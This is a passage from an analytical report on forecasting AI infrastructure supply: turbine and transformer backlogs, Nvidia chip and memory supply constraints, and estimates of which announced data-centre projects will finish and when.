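| April–June 2026 | 20 | 3 | 116 | 0.10 |
| July–September 2026 | 11* | 5* | 122 | 0.16 |

The table omits the last quarter of 2025 because the company forecast signings only "somewhere in the low 20s", which is too imprecise to calculate shipments from. Contracts rose to 83 gigawatts in that quarter.

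Shipments were about 5 gigawatts in both the second quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026. The conversion rate fell from 0.36 to 0.16 between those quarters because the amount under contract more than doubled.

Once factories are full, the conversion rate is M divided by the amount under contract, so it falls whenever contracts grow faster than output. A forecaster who measured a rate of 0.36 in mid-2025 and applied it to the 116 gigawatts under contract in mid-2026 would have predicted deliveries of 42 gigawatts a year, more than twice what GE Vernova could ship. Even the planned rise to 30 gigawatts a year would not have kept up, because it increases output by 50 per cent by 2030, whereas contracts grew by 122 per cent in fifteen months.

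The conversion rate can also recover during a boom. It rose in the third quarter of 2026 because the total under contract grew by only 5 per cent while the enlarged factory raised its output. Contracts and output move for different reasons, so a forecaster should model them separately and calculate each year's conversion rate from them, rather than project a trend in the rate itself.

GE Vernova's wind division has had weak orders and has no queue, so its delivery times can be compared with those for gas turbines. In November 2026 it announced two German orders, one for delivery from August 2027 and the other from November 2027. On the July call the company said that 70 per cent of its 2025 wind equipment orders had come in the second half of that year and that it would deliver them in the second half of 2026. A fixed lead time of about a year describes this business well. Wind turbines are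 different machines, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the queue, but it suggests that a large part of a five-year wait for a gas turbine is spent waiting for a slot.

### Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi

For Siemens Energy, GE Vernova's German rival, a single quarter is misleading in the opposite direction, because it overstates the conversion rate. The company booked 15 gigawatts of gas turbines in its third fiscal quarter, shipped 6 and ended with a backlog of 69, according to Jaffe (2026), in *Natural gas turbine manufacturers see order backlog grow as worldwide demand soars*. The quarter ran from April to June (Penrod, 2026, *Siemens’ gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing*), so it corresponds to GE Vernova's second quarter. Shipping 6 gigawatts a quarter comes to 24 a year, which gives a conversion rate of 0.35 and 2.9 years to clear the backlog.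 But the company expected to deliver only 15 or 16 gigawatts in the full year, which gives a rate of about 0.22 and 4.3 to 4.6 years.

Siemens Energy estimates the wait at about three years, according to Jaffe, or three years or more, according to Penrod. To clear 69 gigawatts in three years, it would have to ship 23 gigawatts a year. It may reach that rate, since it is adding capacity. Alternatively, some customers may have booked turbines for late dates and left earlier slots open, or the quoted wait may apply to medium-sized turbines, where the company has added most capacity. Jaffe also does not separate firm orders from reservations, so the 69 gigawatts may not be comparable with either GE Vernova's 53 gigawatts or its 116. For a turbine ordered from Siemens Energy, a range of three to four and a half years reflects this uncertainty better than a single number.

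Mitsubishi Heavy Industries is harder to assess. Jaffe gives its backlog as 35 gigawatts in one place and as 32, up from 23 in 2025, in another. The first figure refers to large-frame turbines, and the second may use a different scope or date. If no one cancelled, the rise from 23 to 32 means that orders exceeded shipments by 9 gigawatts. This is not enough to calculate a conversion rate, since orders of 12 and shipments of 3 would produce the same growth as orders of 20 and shipments of 11. Mitsubishi aims to double its 2024 capacity, but a forecaster can't use planned output either without knowing that capacity in gigawatts. A quote from the company with a delivery date would be more useful than its published backlog.

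The three order books total about 220 gigawatts at mid-2026, using the higher figure for Mitsubishi. This total mixes different kinds of contract and may count some projects twice if a buyer has reserved slots with more than one manufacturer.

### Transformers and switchgear

A data centre needs switchgear as well as transformers, whether its power comes from the grid or from on-site turbines. Switchgear consists of the breakers and switches that control circuits and cut off faulty ones.

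GE Vernova sells them through its Electrification division, which had an equipment backlog of $41 billion at mid-2026 and expected revenue of $14.5 billion to $15 billion for the year. Dividing the middle of that range by the backlog gives an annual conversion rate of 0.36, which means the backlog would take 2.8 years to clear. The true wait is longer because the revenue includes services and software, while the backlog includes only equipment. If equipment made up 80 per cent of the revenue, the backlog would take 3.5 years to clear.

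The division's backlog grew by 69 per cent in a year and its revenue by 68 per cent, so its conversion rate hardly changed. Both increases include Prolec GE, a transformer maker that GE Vernova previously owned jointly and has now bought outright. Prolec brought a backlog of about $5 billion, according to the first-quarter results in GE Vernova (2026), and sales of nearly $900 million a quarter. Without Prolec, revenue grew by 29 per cent and the equipment backlog by roughly 50 per cent, so the conversion rate of the older business fell from about 0.36 to 0.32. Its output is growing, as in the constant-rate model, but more slowly than its backlog.

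The Prolec figures also give a rough rate for transformers alone. Annual sales of $3.6 billion against a backlog of $5 billion give a rate of 0.72 and a period of 17 months. That is far below the four years that *Large-Scale Data Center Integration in Power Systems* gives as the upper end of the wait for large power transformers. Both figures can be right because the company-wide average covers all unit sizes and customers, while the longest waits fall on new buyers of the largest units. For a developer who needs one large transformer, the quoted lead time for that unit is a better estimate than the average, with four years as a cautious value until a quote arrives.

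Transformer shortages will probably ease gradually. Siemens Energy plans to expand its transformer capacity by 50 per cent by 2030, according to Penrod, or about 11 per cent a year over four years. American buyers can get some transformers from foreign factories. In the first half of 2026, GE Vernova booked $800 million of American transformer orders that its plants around the world will fill, which it could not do before it fully owned Prolec.

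GE Vernova gives its switchgear backlog in dollars and its output in units. Air-insulated switchgear accounts for about $5 billion of backlog. The company shipped about 9,000 units in 2025 and planned about 10,500 for 2026, an increase of 17 per cent. Calculating how long the backlog would take to deliver also requires the average price per unit, which is missing. At an illustrative $200,000 each, the backlog would be 25,000 units and would take 2.4 years at the 2026 rate. At half that price, it would take 4.8 years. The company says only that the backlog will support revenue growth for "multiple years". A forecaster can use the 17 per cent increase as evidence of how fast output is growing, but needs a manufacturer's quote for the lead time.

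### From order books to data-centre power

Companies usually report their headline backlog in dollars, which is a poor guide to when turbines will arrive. GE Vernova's backlog stood at $176 billion in mid-2026, and the company expected revenue of about $46 billion for the year. At that rate it would clear the backlog in 3.8 years, two years less than the turbine figures imply at 20 gigawatts a year. But about half of the backlog was services, such as maintaining turbines already running, which add no new capacity, and the rest included wind turbines and grid equipment. By the end of September the total had reached $197 billion, with $104 billion for equipment and $93 billion for services, according to ServerNews.

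Prices distort the dollar figures further. ServerNews reports that GE Vernova expects its average price per kilowatt to be almost 50 per cent higher in 2026 than in 2025. Orders for the same number of gigawatts would then add almost 50 per cent more dollars to the backlog. Product mix also affects the totals, because aeroderivatives cost more per kilowatt than large turbines. Where a company publishes only dollars, a forecaster should divide new orders by a recent price per kilowatt, and older orders by the price in the year they were placed, before comparing them with output.

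GE Vernova describes its turbine customers as about 80 per cent traditional buyers and 20 per cent data centres, but it is unclear whether these are shares of customers or of gigawatts. If they are shares of gigawatts, and orders from both groups are filled at the same pace, data centres will receive about 4 of the 20 gigawatts shipped each year. They may receive less at first, because many joined the queue recently. However, some of the traditional buyers are utilities that will use their turbines to supply data centres through the grid, and the 20 per cent does not appear to include these turbines.

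The share is higher for grid equipment. Data centres placed 43 per cent of the Electrification division's orders in the second quarter ($2.7 billion of $6.3 billion). They ordered more than twice as much in the first half of 2026 as in all of 2025. Because these orders are recent, data centres' share of deliveries will stay below their share of new orders for some time. Data centres may also be displacing other buyers. Christian Bruch, Siemens Energy's chief executive, said that demand from data centres and the United States had led many other turbine customers to put off decisions.

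A gigawatt of turbine orders also does not always add a gigawatt of facility power, because some customers buy aeroderivatives to run a site for its first years and large turbines to take over later. Both appear in the order book, but they serve the same load one after the other. A forecaster who adds their capacities will overestimate how much computing the site can support.

Finally, a turbine takes time to start running after it ships. Strazik put this time at perhaps six months for an aeroderivative and 18 months for a large turbine. An aeroderivative that ships two years before a large turbine can thus supply power three years earlier. The large turbines that GE Vernova ships in 2030 and 2031 will mostly start up in 2032 and 2033. For a large turbine ordered at the end of 2026, a forecast should allow for shipment in 2031 or early 2032 and power between the middle of 2032 and the autumn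 of 2033.

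## Measuring how fast chip and memory output can rise

GE Vernova plans to raise its turbine output 50% by 2030. Revenue at Nvidia, the largest seller of accelerators, has been doubling in slightly less than a year. Its physical output has grown more slowly because each new generation sells for more per gigawatt. Nvidia began volume shipments of Vera Rubin, its newest generation of accelerators and servers, in the quarter to October 2026. It gave neither a shipment count nor an average price, according to Blackwood (2026), in *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*. Forecasters therefore have to infer the number of accelerators from Nvidia's revenue, its suppliers' expansion plans and a few contracts that state how many chips a customer will get.

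### The factories behind an accelerator

Each of Nvidia's current accelerators combines two large pieces of processor silicon, called dies, with eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory. The scarcest input sets the yearly output:

accelerators = the smallest of (working dies ÷ 2, packages, memory stacks ÷ 8, places in servers)

Ten per cent more of any other input adds nothing.

TSMC fabricates the dies. A new leading-edge plant usually takes two to three years to build and equip, and longer to reach full output, so a plant started in late 2026 will contribute little before 2029. TSMC can respond sooner by installing machines in its existing buildings or by reallocating wafers from other customers to Nvidia. Fabrication has less public evidence than any other stage. In a November announcement about its suppliers, Nvidia (2026) listed TSMC among the partners expanding capacity but gave no wafer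 volumes or dates.

TSMC also does much of the packaging, with a process called CoWoS. Two specialist companies, Amkor and SPIL, are adding capacity. Amkor is expanding in Arizona and South Korea. SPIL's new lines in Taiwan, which Nvidia is helping to fund, will raise the capacity reserved for Nvidia by mid-2029, more than two years after the agreement.

Every package also sits on a substrate, a small multilayer circuit board that connects it to the rest of the server. Kinsus, a Taiwanese maker, plans to raise its substrate capacity for Nvidia to more than 3.5 times the current level. It expects to start production in the second half of 2027 and to have all the added capacity in the third quarter of 2028. Nvidia's earlier deals, signed with six suppliers in October, cover substrates, packaging, chip testing and the optical parts that link servers. They should bring extra supply from 2027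 through 2028, according to *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity* (Uko, 2026).

Three companies, SK hynix, Samsung and Micron, make the high-bandwidth memory. Their new plants take about as long to build as TSMC's. They can increase output sooner by converting lines that make ordinary memory, but that leaves less memory for computers and phones. This may already be happening. In its *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results*, Nvidia said that high memory and system prices had slowed sales of consumer PCs.

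Foxconn and the other manufacturers that assemble servers need floor space, power for testing and trained staff, all of which they can add faster than a chipmaker can build a plant. Large customers are also getting quicker at deploying finished racks. They brought Vera Rubin into production in about a month, half the time they had needed for Grace Blackwell, the previous generation (Kerravala, 2026, *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*). Epoch AI's assumption of one quarter between sale and deployment may now be too long for the largest cloud companies when their data halls and power are ready.

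### Estimating the ramp limit from quarterly sales

The simplest estimate of a ramp limit uses successive quarters of shipments. Nvidia reports only revenue, but its growth has been remarkably steady.

| Quarter ending | Nvidia revenue ($bn) | Growth on previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 46.7 | |
| October 2025 | 57.0 | 22% |
| January 2026 | 68.1 | 20% |
| April 2026 | 81.6 | 20% |
| July 2026 | 96.2 | 18% |
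| October 2026 | 115.8 | 20% |

Average growth is 20 per cent a quarter, which compounds to 107 per cent a year. Data centres account for about 93 per cent of the latest total, so the total is a fair guide to the data-centre business.

Observed output growth equals the fastest rate suppliers could achieve only if they could have sold more than they made. Otherwise it is a lower bound, since factories might have expanded faster if demand had been higher. Nvidia seems to have been able to sell more than it made. In November 2025 it said that "cloud GPUs are sold out", and a year later its managers still described demand as greater than supply, according to 东方财富网's *英伟达财报电话会* (2026), a Chinese account of the company's November call.

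Nvidia expects revenue of $130 billion, plus or minus 3 per cent, for the quarter ending in January 2027. That is 12 per cent more than in the October quarter, but secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) points out that the January quarter has an extra week. Revenue per week would rise by only 4 per cent. Nvidia tends to forecast cautiously, however. It expected $108 billion for the October quarter and took in 7 per cent more. If it beats the new forecast by the same margin, weekly revenue will grow by 12 per cent, still less than in any quarter in the table.

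The company nevertheless expects revenue to grow by about 75 per cent in fiscal 2028, which runs from February 2027 to January 2028. It raised this outlook from 70 per cent in November, partly because suppliers had promised more. Annual growth compares one year's average with the next, so it does not directly show how fast output must rise within the year. To meet the outlook, revenue would have to grow by 16 to 18 per cent every quarter, starting from the January quarter adjusted for its extra week, which is almost as fast as the recent ramp.

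Suppliers' announced capacity plans give a separate estimate of growth. If a supplier plans to multiply its capacity by m over n years, the growth rate is m^(1/n) − 1 a year. The October agreements include a combined 2.5-fold increase in substrate capacity over three years, or 36 per cent a year. Kinsus's plan implies about 100 per cent a year, but it covers only one supplier. Testing capacity is due to double from 2026 to 2027. SPIL's capacity for optical parts is due to grow fifteenfold by mid-2027. That increase suggests a very small base and doesn't indicate how many accelerators Nvidia can ship.

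Substrate capacity growing at 36 per cent a year cannot support a yearly doubling of accelerators for long, unless factories have spare capacity or other makers fill the gap. New capacity arrives in steps, and Kinsus's will add little to supply in 2027. But revenue can keep growing faster than substrate supply, because the value of each accelerator is rising.

### Separating more chips from better chips

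Nvidia's revenue per gigawatt of data-centre capacity was roughly $18 billion with its older Hopper generation and $25 billion with Grace Blackwell, and is about $40 billion with Vera Rubin, according to SiliconANGLE. Dividing Nvidia's revenue by these figures converts it to gigawatts, which removes most of the effect of price changes.

Nvidia's data-centre revenue was $107.6 billion in the October quarter. About $20 billion of that came from Vera Rubin, according to *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026). That $20 billion corresponds to half a gigawatt. If the remaining $87.6 billion all came from Grace Blackwell, it corresponds to 3.5 gigawatts. Nvidia therefore shipped equipment for about 4 gigawatts in the quarter, an annual rate of 16 gigawatts. A year earlier, quarterly data-centre revenue of $51.2 billion corresponded to about 2 gigawatts.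 Capacity shipped thus roughly doubled, a slightly smaller increase than the 110 per cent rise in revenue. The true capacity figures are probably somewhat lower, because data-centre revenue includes processors and networking that Nvidia sells separately.

The gap between revenue growth and gigawatt growth should widen as Vera Rubin takes over. If Vera Rubin accounts for half of data-centre revenue in the January quarter and four fifths in fiscal 2028, and Nvidia meets its outlook, equipment shipments would rise from about 14.5 gigawatts in fiscal 2027 to 19 in fiscal 2028. Shipments would thus grow by a third while revenue grew by 75 per cent. If Vera Rubin made up only half of fiscal 2028 revenue, gigawatts would grow by 54 per cent, and if it made up all of it, by 19 per cent. Applying the 75 per cent revenue growth to gigawatts would give a fiscal 2028 forecast of at least 25 gigawatts.

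If compute per watt keeps rising by about 40 per cent a year, as it has at the largest sites, a third more gigawatts would raise the compute Nvidia ships by nearly 90 per cent. Factories can supply much of this increase without making more accelerators. Grace Blackwell and Vera Rubin accelerators both use two large dies and eight memory stacks, so a packaging line that switches to Vera Rubin can deliver far more compute from a similar number of packages. But the new dies and memory are harder to make, and there may be more defects in the first months of a switch.

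A budget also buys fewer gigawatts with Vera Rubin. At $40 billion for Nvidia's equipment alone, a gigawatt of facility power costs between $41 billion and $50 billion in total, depending on which kind of gigawatt Nvidia means. Epoch AI's figure is $30 billion. A $300 billion budget would therefore pay for six or seven gigawatts of facility power instead of ten.

### From memory stacks to gigawatts of power

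Forecasters can use memory or packaging output to calculate how much power the resulting accelerators will need. Nvidia expects a 4.25-gigawatt campus in Ohio, which OpenAI will lease, to hold about 1.5 million Nvidia GPUs in each generation, worth $150 billion to $200 billion. That is about 2.83 kilowatts per accelerator, including its share of the power for the server, the network and possibly the cooling. Revenue per gigawatt is $35 billion to $47 billion, consistent with the $40 billion figure for Vera Rubin.

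Suppose memory makers deliver 40 million stacks a year for these accelerators. This round number is illustrative, since Nvidia does not disclose how many stacks it buys.

1. If 5 per cent of the stacks fail or end up in packages that fail, 38 million remain.
2. At eight stacks each, they are enough for 4.75 million accelerators.
3. At 2.83 kilowatts each, the accelerators need 13.5 gigawatts.

A calculation from packaging output starts at the second step, because each finished package is one accelerator. If packaging plants could complete only 4 million packages, the total would be 11.3 gigawatts and 6 million good stacks would go unused.

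Nvidia does not state whether the 4.25 gigawatts is IT power or facility power. The estimate of 13.5 gigawatts is correct if it is facility power, but if it is IT power, the same accelerators need 17.5 gigawatts of facility power at a peak PUE of 1.3. This uncertainty affects the estimate much more than the assumed failure rate does. The developer's permits or grid application should show which measure applies.

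The revenue-per-gigawatt figures could also refer to either IT power or facility power, but they fit IT power better. Epoch AI estimates that all servers and networks cost $26 billion per gigawatt of IT power, slightly more than the $25 billion that Nvidia earns per gigawatt from Grace Blackwell. Per gigawatt of facility power, Epoch AI's estimate is only about $20 billion, which is less than Nvidia's revenue. If the figures refer to IT power, the 16 gigawatts that Nvidia now ships a year need about 21 gigawatts of facility power.

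To ship 16 gigawatts a year at 2.83 kilowatts per accelerator, Nvidia would need 5.6 million accelerators and, with the same failure rate, 48 million memory stacks. If memory makers publish plans for fewer stacks, either the power-per-accelerator figure or the revenue estimate is wrong.

Contracts that state a number of chips are easier to convert to gigawatts. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, will deploy another 2 million Nvidia GPUs between late July 2026 and July 2028, or a million a year, according to Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026). At the Ohio ratio, each year's chips need 2.8 gigawatts, equivalent to 18 per cent of what Nvidia currently ships. AWS has to obtain that much additional power each year unless it replaces older chips at sites it already runs.

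### What Nvidia's commitments buy

Nvidia secures supply with purchase commitments, which oblige it to take goods later, and prepayments, which it makes before the supplier delivers. Its commitments for supply and capacity rose from $119 billion in April 2026 to $279 billion in July and $390 billion in October. The July increase was mainly for memory. The Korean news report *엔비디아, 공급망 확보 약정 386조원…"주로 메모리 조달"* (정, 2026) attributes the commitments mainly to long-term contracts with Samsung, SK hynix and Micron.

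Commitments more than doubled in the three months to July, while revenue grew by 18 per cent. No memory maker could have expanded that quickly. The new contracts determined who would get future output, and at least part of the increase in commitments may reflect higher memory prices.

These commitments are a backlog for the suppliers, but they come with a schedule, so a forecaster does not need a conversion rate. Of the $279 billion, $92 billion was scheduled for the six months to January 2027, $87 billion for fiscal 2028, $88 billion for fiscal 2029 and $12 billion for later years. Nvidia's revenue and margin figures imply that the goods it sells in the six months to January 2027 will cost it about $66 billion. The remaining $26 billion scheduled for that period probably pays for inventory or for production that Nvidia will use later.

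The commitments appear to cover less of the following year. If revenue grows by 75 per cent and Nvidia achieves the 72 to 73 per cent gross margin it expects, the goods it sells in fiscal 2028 will cost about $204 billion. The July commitments covered 43 per cent of that. The $111 billion added by October may have covered much of the rest, though some of it could be for later years.

A buyer's commitment can move it ahead of others in the queue, and it can give a supplier the money or confidence to build. Suppose memory makers will produce 60 million stacks next year, and a contract raises one company's share from 36 million to 42 million. If none fail, the extra 6 million stacks are enough for 750,000 accelerators, or about 2 gigawatts. Rivals get 6 million fewer stacks, and world output stays the same. If the contract also leads a memory maker to build a plant, world output will rise, but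 only two or three years later.

The packaging agreements are clearer cases of new capacity. Nvidia's July agreement with Amkor was worth $1.5 billion, according to Evertiq's *Nvidia, Amkor sign $1.5 billion chip packaging agreement* (2026). Hsiao (2026), in *Amkor, Nvidia widen AI packaging partnership as US capacity expands*, reported that it included a prepayment towards expansion in the United States. A further agreement in October brought the total to nearly $3 billion. However, Amkor might have built some of this capacity without Nvidia's money, and other buyers can't use whatever it reserves for Nvidia. AMD, a rival chip designer, is also investing in suppliers' capacity, according to Wang (2026), in *AMD, Nvidia target substrate capacity amid 4x expansion constraints*.

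Both effects count in a forecast of Nvidia's own shipments. In a forecast of the world's compute, a forecaster should count only capacity with a named factory and a date. The memory contracts should be treated as a change in who gets the output until a memory maker ties them to a new plant. How readily memory makers build will depend partly on how much they fear a slump. Nvidia's growth can also overstate how fast the industry can raise output if Nvidia grows by taking supply from companies that design other accelerators.

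Nvidia's total commitments are the wrong figure for measuring how fast chip output can rise, because they include money promised to customers' data centres, which does not raise that output. In July the total was $366 billion, of which $87 billion was for cloud services, leases, investments and Nvidia's own capital expenditure. By October, commitments to suppliers and customers together had reached $540 billion, according to Shilov.

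### The scarcest input in late 2026

Memory is the most likely limit on accelerator output in late 2026. Nvidia put most of its new supply money into memory in the summer. High memory prices were slowing PC sales at the same time, as one would expect if accelerators were drawing memory away from other products. Nvidia also raised its fiscal 2028 outlook when suppliers offered more, which suggests that limited supply, though not necessarily of memory, had been holding the forecast down.

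None of this is strong evidence that memory is the scarcest input. A company may sign a three-year memory contract to fix the price, even if it could get enough memory without one. The sums may be large because memory is expensive. Nvidia is also paying to expand substrate, packaging and testing capacity, which it would have little reason to do if it expected memory to remain the only limit. Much of that capacity will arrive in 2027 and 2028, so any of these inputs could become the scarcest before then. TSMC's wafers could already be the limit, and we could not tell from Nvidia's disclosures.

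Stocks of unfinished goods would be better evidence. Processor dies should pile up if memory is the limit, and both dies and memory should pile up if packaging is. Nvidia's total inventory rose from $25.8 billion to $31.6 billion in the July quarter, but the company was preparing to launch Vera Rubin, which would have raised inventory anyway. The total also does not separate memory from dies, and suppliers hold some of the stock.

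Chip supply may not be the limit for every customer. Nvidia gives priority to buyers whose sites are ready and whose funding is in place, according to 东方财富网, so a lack of buildings, power or money is evidently delaying some orders.

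## Estimating which data-centre projects finish, and when

Developers announce far more data centres than they complete. For each planned site, a forecaster has to estimate how likely the developer is to finish it and when it will open.

### Forecasting from project records

In *Estimating Aggregate Data Center Investment with Project-level Data*, five Federal Reserve Board economists (Brandsaas, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) forecast American data-centre investment from three quantities: the share of projects that developers abandon, the time from plan to construction start, and the time from start to completion. They estimated these from records of 3,916 data-centre projects between 2003 and September 2025, kept by Dodge Construction Network, a company that tracks building projects. Most records give the project's stage and estimated cost, which usually includes the servers as well as the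 building.

| | All projects | Projects over $250 million |
|---|---|---|
| Share abandoned in planning | 33% | 30% |
| Plan to start, average | 11 months | 15 months |
| Plan to start, median | 6 months | 9 months |
| Start to completion, average | 9 months | 20 months |

Koeva Brooks found that only 9 per cent of firms delayed or abandoned their new plants. The rate for data-centre projects is probably higher because Dodge lists many projects at an earlier stage, before the developer has committed much money.

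Construction time rises with cost:

months = 19.15 + 2.15 × ln(cost in $bn)

A $1 billion project takes 19 months, and a $30 billion project, roughly a gigawatt, takes 26.5 months. The second figure is an extrapolation, because nine in ten of the large projects in the sample cost less than about $1.1 billion. Only 48 of the large projects had a recorded completion.

The forecast takes four steps:

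1. Date the start of construction by adding 11 months to the month in which the plan entered the records, or use the actual date if work has begun.
2. Calculate the construction time from the formula.
3. Spread the project's cost evenly over those months.
4. Draw at random which planned projects developers abandon, add up the spending on the rest, and repeat 1,000 times.

Assuming that a project's spending is spread evenly over time is a compromise, because contractors on very large buildings do about half of the work by value in the first year, but servers go in near the end.

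The US national accounts have no single line for data centres, so Brandsaas and colleagues built one to check their results. They added spending on data-centre buildings to the amount by which computer purchases exceeded their 2015–2022 trend. Their simulated investment follows this series closely into 2025. But investment at that point was far below their forecast for 2026, and many of the simulated projects had already started. The check is therefore a better test of the spending pattern than of the abandonment rate.

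In the average simulation, investment rises from an annual rate of $60 billion in the fourth quarter of 2024 to $180 billion in the fourth quarter of 2025 and $370 billion in the second quarter of 2026. In nine in ten simulations, the 2026 figure is between $240 billion and $450 billion. Forecasts for late 2027 depend mostly on plans that developers have yet to make. Annual investment reaches about $360 billion if new plans arrive at a quarter of their 2024–2025 pace, $610 billion at the same pace and $930 billion at twice the pace. At $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power, this range would pay for 12 to 31 gigawatts a year. If Vera Rubin equipment raises the cost to between $41 billion and $50 billion per gigawatt, the same range would pay for 7 to 23 gigawatts a year.

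Spending in early 2026 seems to have met or exceeded the forecast. Epoch AI's estimate of 1.4 per cent of GDP for the first quarter is about $430 billion a year, assuming GDP of about $31 trillion. The Federal Reserve forecast for that quarter lies between $180 billion and $370 billion. The gap may partly reflect different definitions, since Brandsaas and colleagues exclude computer purchases that fit the old trend.

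It is harder to tell which of the 2027 scenarios is on course. *A bend in the trajectory* (Munis, 2026) cites a report by Wood Mackenzie, an energy consultancy, that developers added 25 gigawatts in the fourth quarter of 2025. This was a slowdown, but at $30 billion per gigawatt it comes to $750 billion, more than four times the average quarter in the Dodge records. Wood Mackenzie evidently counts many projects that Dodge does not.

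Dollar forecasts also convert poorly into gigawatts. SynMax's *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026) puts American additions in 2025 at about 11 gigawatts, which would have cost $330 billion at $30 billion per gigawatt. But Brandsaas and colleagues' forecast for 2025 never exceeds an annual rate of $180 billion. Owners may have opened some halls long before filling them with servers, and some of the spending will have occurred in earlier years. Applying the method directly to each project's gigawatts is a safer way to forecast capacity.

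### Four invented projects

Suppose a forecaster is tracking four projects at the start of January 2027, each costing $30 billion per gigawatt. Project A is under construction, so the forecaster counts it in full. The other three are in planning, and each has a 67 per cent chance of going ahead.

Developers entered project C, a half-gigawatt site costing $15 billion, in the records in October 2026. Adding 11 months gives a start in September 2027. The formula gives 25 months of construction, so the site finishes in October 2029. Spending is $15 billion divided by 25, or $0.6 billion a month, which makes $7.2 billion in 2028. Multiplying by 0.67 gives expected spending of $4.8 billion. The same steps for all four projects give this table:

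| Project | Capacity (GW) | In planning since | Construction | 2028 spending if built ($bn) | Expected 2028 spending ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | (under way) | Jul 2026 – Apr 2028 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.2 | Jul 2026 | Jun 2027 – May 2029 | 3.1 | 2.1 |
| C | 0.5 | Oct 2026 | Sep 2027 – Oct 2029 | 7.2 | 4.8 |
| D | 1.0 | Jan 2027 | Dec 2027 – Feb 2030 | 13.6 | 9.1 |
| Total | 1.8 | | | 24.4 | 16.5 |

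Expected capacity is 0.1 gigawatts at the end of 2028, 0.57 at the end of 2029 and 1.24 at the end of 2030, compared with the 1.8 gigawatts the developers announced.

The final total cannot be 1.24 gigawatts, because project D adds either one gigawatt or nothing. The median outcome is 1.3 gigawatts, and there is a one-in-three chance of 0.8 gigawatts or less. Brandsaas and colleagues' forecasts are lopsided in the same way, because a few very large projects, such as OpenAI's Stargate, account for so much of the planned spending.

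Their simulations also assume that each project survives or fails independently. If projects B, C and D all depended on the same tenant, the average would still be 1.24 gigawatts, but the result would be either 1.8 or 0.1. A fall in the expected returns to AI could likewise stop many projects at once, so the true range is probably wider than the published one.

Small delays can affect a forecast for a particular year more than abandonment does. Raising the abandonment rate from 33 to 45 per cent, the top of its historical range, lowers expected capacity at the end of 2029 from 0.57 to 0.49 gigawatts. Using the 15-month planning time of large projects instead of 11 months lowers it to 0.23 gigawatts, because project C then finishes in early 2030.

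Of every 100 plans, 67 eventually start, but applying that rate to old plans overstates their chances. Half of the 67 start within six months, which leaves about 33 future starters in planning alongside up to 33 projects that will never start. If developers keep those projects listed, a plan that has waited six months has only an even chance of going ahead. A plan that has waited 26 months has about one chance in six, because nine tenths of the 67 have started by then.

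The estimates are probably somewhat too optimistic during a boom. A project that entered planning in 2024 is in the sample if it broke ground by September 2025, but usually not if it was still waiting. A project counts as abandoned only after 48 months, unless its developer openly gives up sooner. Recent projects that started quickly therefore enter the averages before recent projects that were slow or failed.

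### Why announcements mislead

Developers initially planned to open nearly 600 data-centre projects, totalling more than 30 gigawatts, in 2026. By April 2026, SynMax, which tracks construction by satellite and sells the results, considered about 200 projects, totalling about 10 gigawatts, likely to open that year. In Texas, developers expected 4.7 gigawatts of data centres, about half of them for cryptocurrency mining, to be online by August 2026. SynMax judged in its *ERCOT 2026 Vulcan Summer Analysis* that 3.1 gigawatts of this would probably miss the date.

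A project that misses its planned opening year can still open later. If developers open 10 of the 30 gigawatts scheduled for 2026 on time and abandon another 10, matching the one-third abandonment rate in the Dodge records, the remaining 10 are late. A forecaster who treats all 20 missing gigawatts as cancelled will underestimate capacity in 2027 and 2028.

Sightline Climate (2026), a research firm, tracks 777 data centres of more than 50 megawatts that developers have announced since 2024. At least 16 gigawatts were due to open in 2026, but only about 5 were under construction. The other 11 had passed no milestone since being announced, and construction typically takes 12 to 18 months. Delays affected 26 per cent of the capacity expected in 2025, and Sightline said it would not be surprising if 30–50 per cent of the 2026 capacity were delayed.

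News outlets turned this into the claim that half of American capacity was delayed or cancelled. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, objected that Sightline's list leaves out much of what companies are building. They counted more than 5 gigawatts under construction at the two largest cloud companies alone. SynMax's figures support their objection. Sightline counted nearly 6 gigawatts of openings in 2025, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026), while SynMax counted about 11 in the United States alone. Sightline's list begins with announcements from 2024, so it misses older projects, which are the most likely to open on time.

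Knuhtsen and colleagues at SemiAnalysis, which sells a rival tracker, point out that their forecast for the end of 2026 changed by only about 1 per cent in six months for sites that the large cloud companies build themselves, and by less than 5 per cent for sites that others build to rent out. A stable forecast may be accurate or just slow to change, so comparing it with actual openings would provide better evidence. Still, Sightline's 30–50 per cent is best read as a slippage rate for recently announced projects, and applying it to all capacity due in a year would overstate the delays.

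Some trackers also count capacity in a year for which the developer never promised it. Cloudburst, a developer in Texas, announced a 1.2-gigawatt site of which only 50 megawatts would open in 2026. According to Knuhtsen and colleagues, some public estimates count the whole site in 2026. In June 2025, APR Energy announced a 400-megawatt campus with a first phase planned for early 2026, while it was still looking for partners and a customer.

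Even a well-advanced project can fall behind schedule. DataOne, which was building a site in New Jersey for the cloud company Nebius, promised 100 megawatts by the end of 2025. The shell went up quickly, but late deliveries and the installation of cooling and electrical equipment delayed the rest. About 25 megawatts were running at the end of the year, and 50 by January or February. Knuhtsen and colleagues note that this was still very fast by industry standards.

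Under one test, a project counts as firm once it has at least two, and preferably all three, of the following: control of the land, a defined source of power, and permits. Orders for equipment with long lead times are further evidence, because they require deposits. A forecaster can check most of this in public records. Projects that fail the test belong in the forecast for 2028 or later, even if their developers announce earlier dates.

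Once construction begins, a project's size may affect its build time less than it used to. SynMax examined 138 projects due in 2025 and found that the median build was five months faster than its earlier baseline, and that large campuses often finished as quickly as small ones. It attributes the speed to modular designs and temporary structures, such as the large tents where Meta installed accelerators while the permanent buildings were unfinished. The finding about large campuses conflicts with the Federal Reserve formula, which adds about seven months for a project costing $30 billion instead of $1 billion. SynMax has more recent data on large sites, but its selection of projects due in 2025 may favour fast builders.

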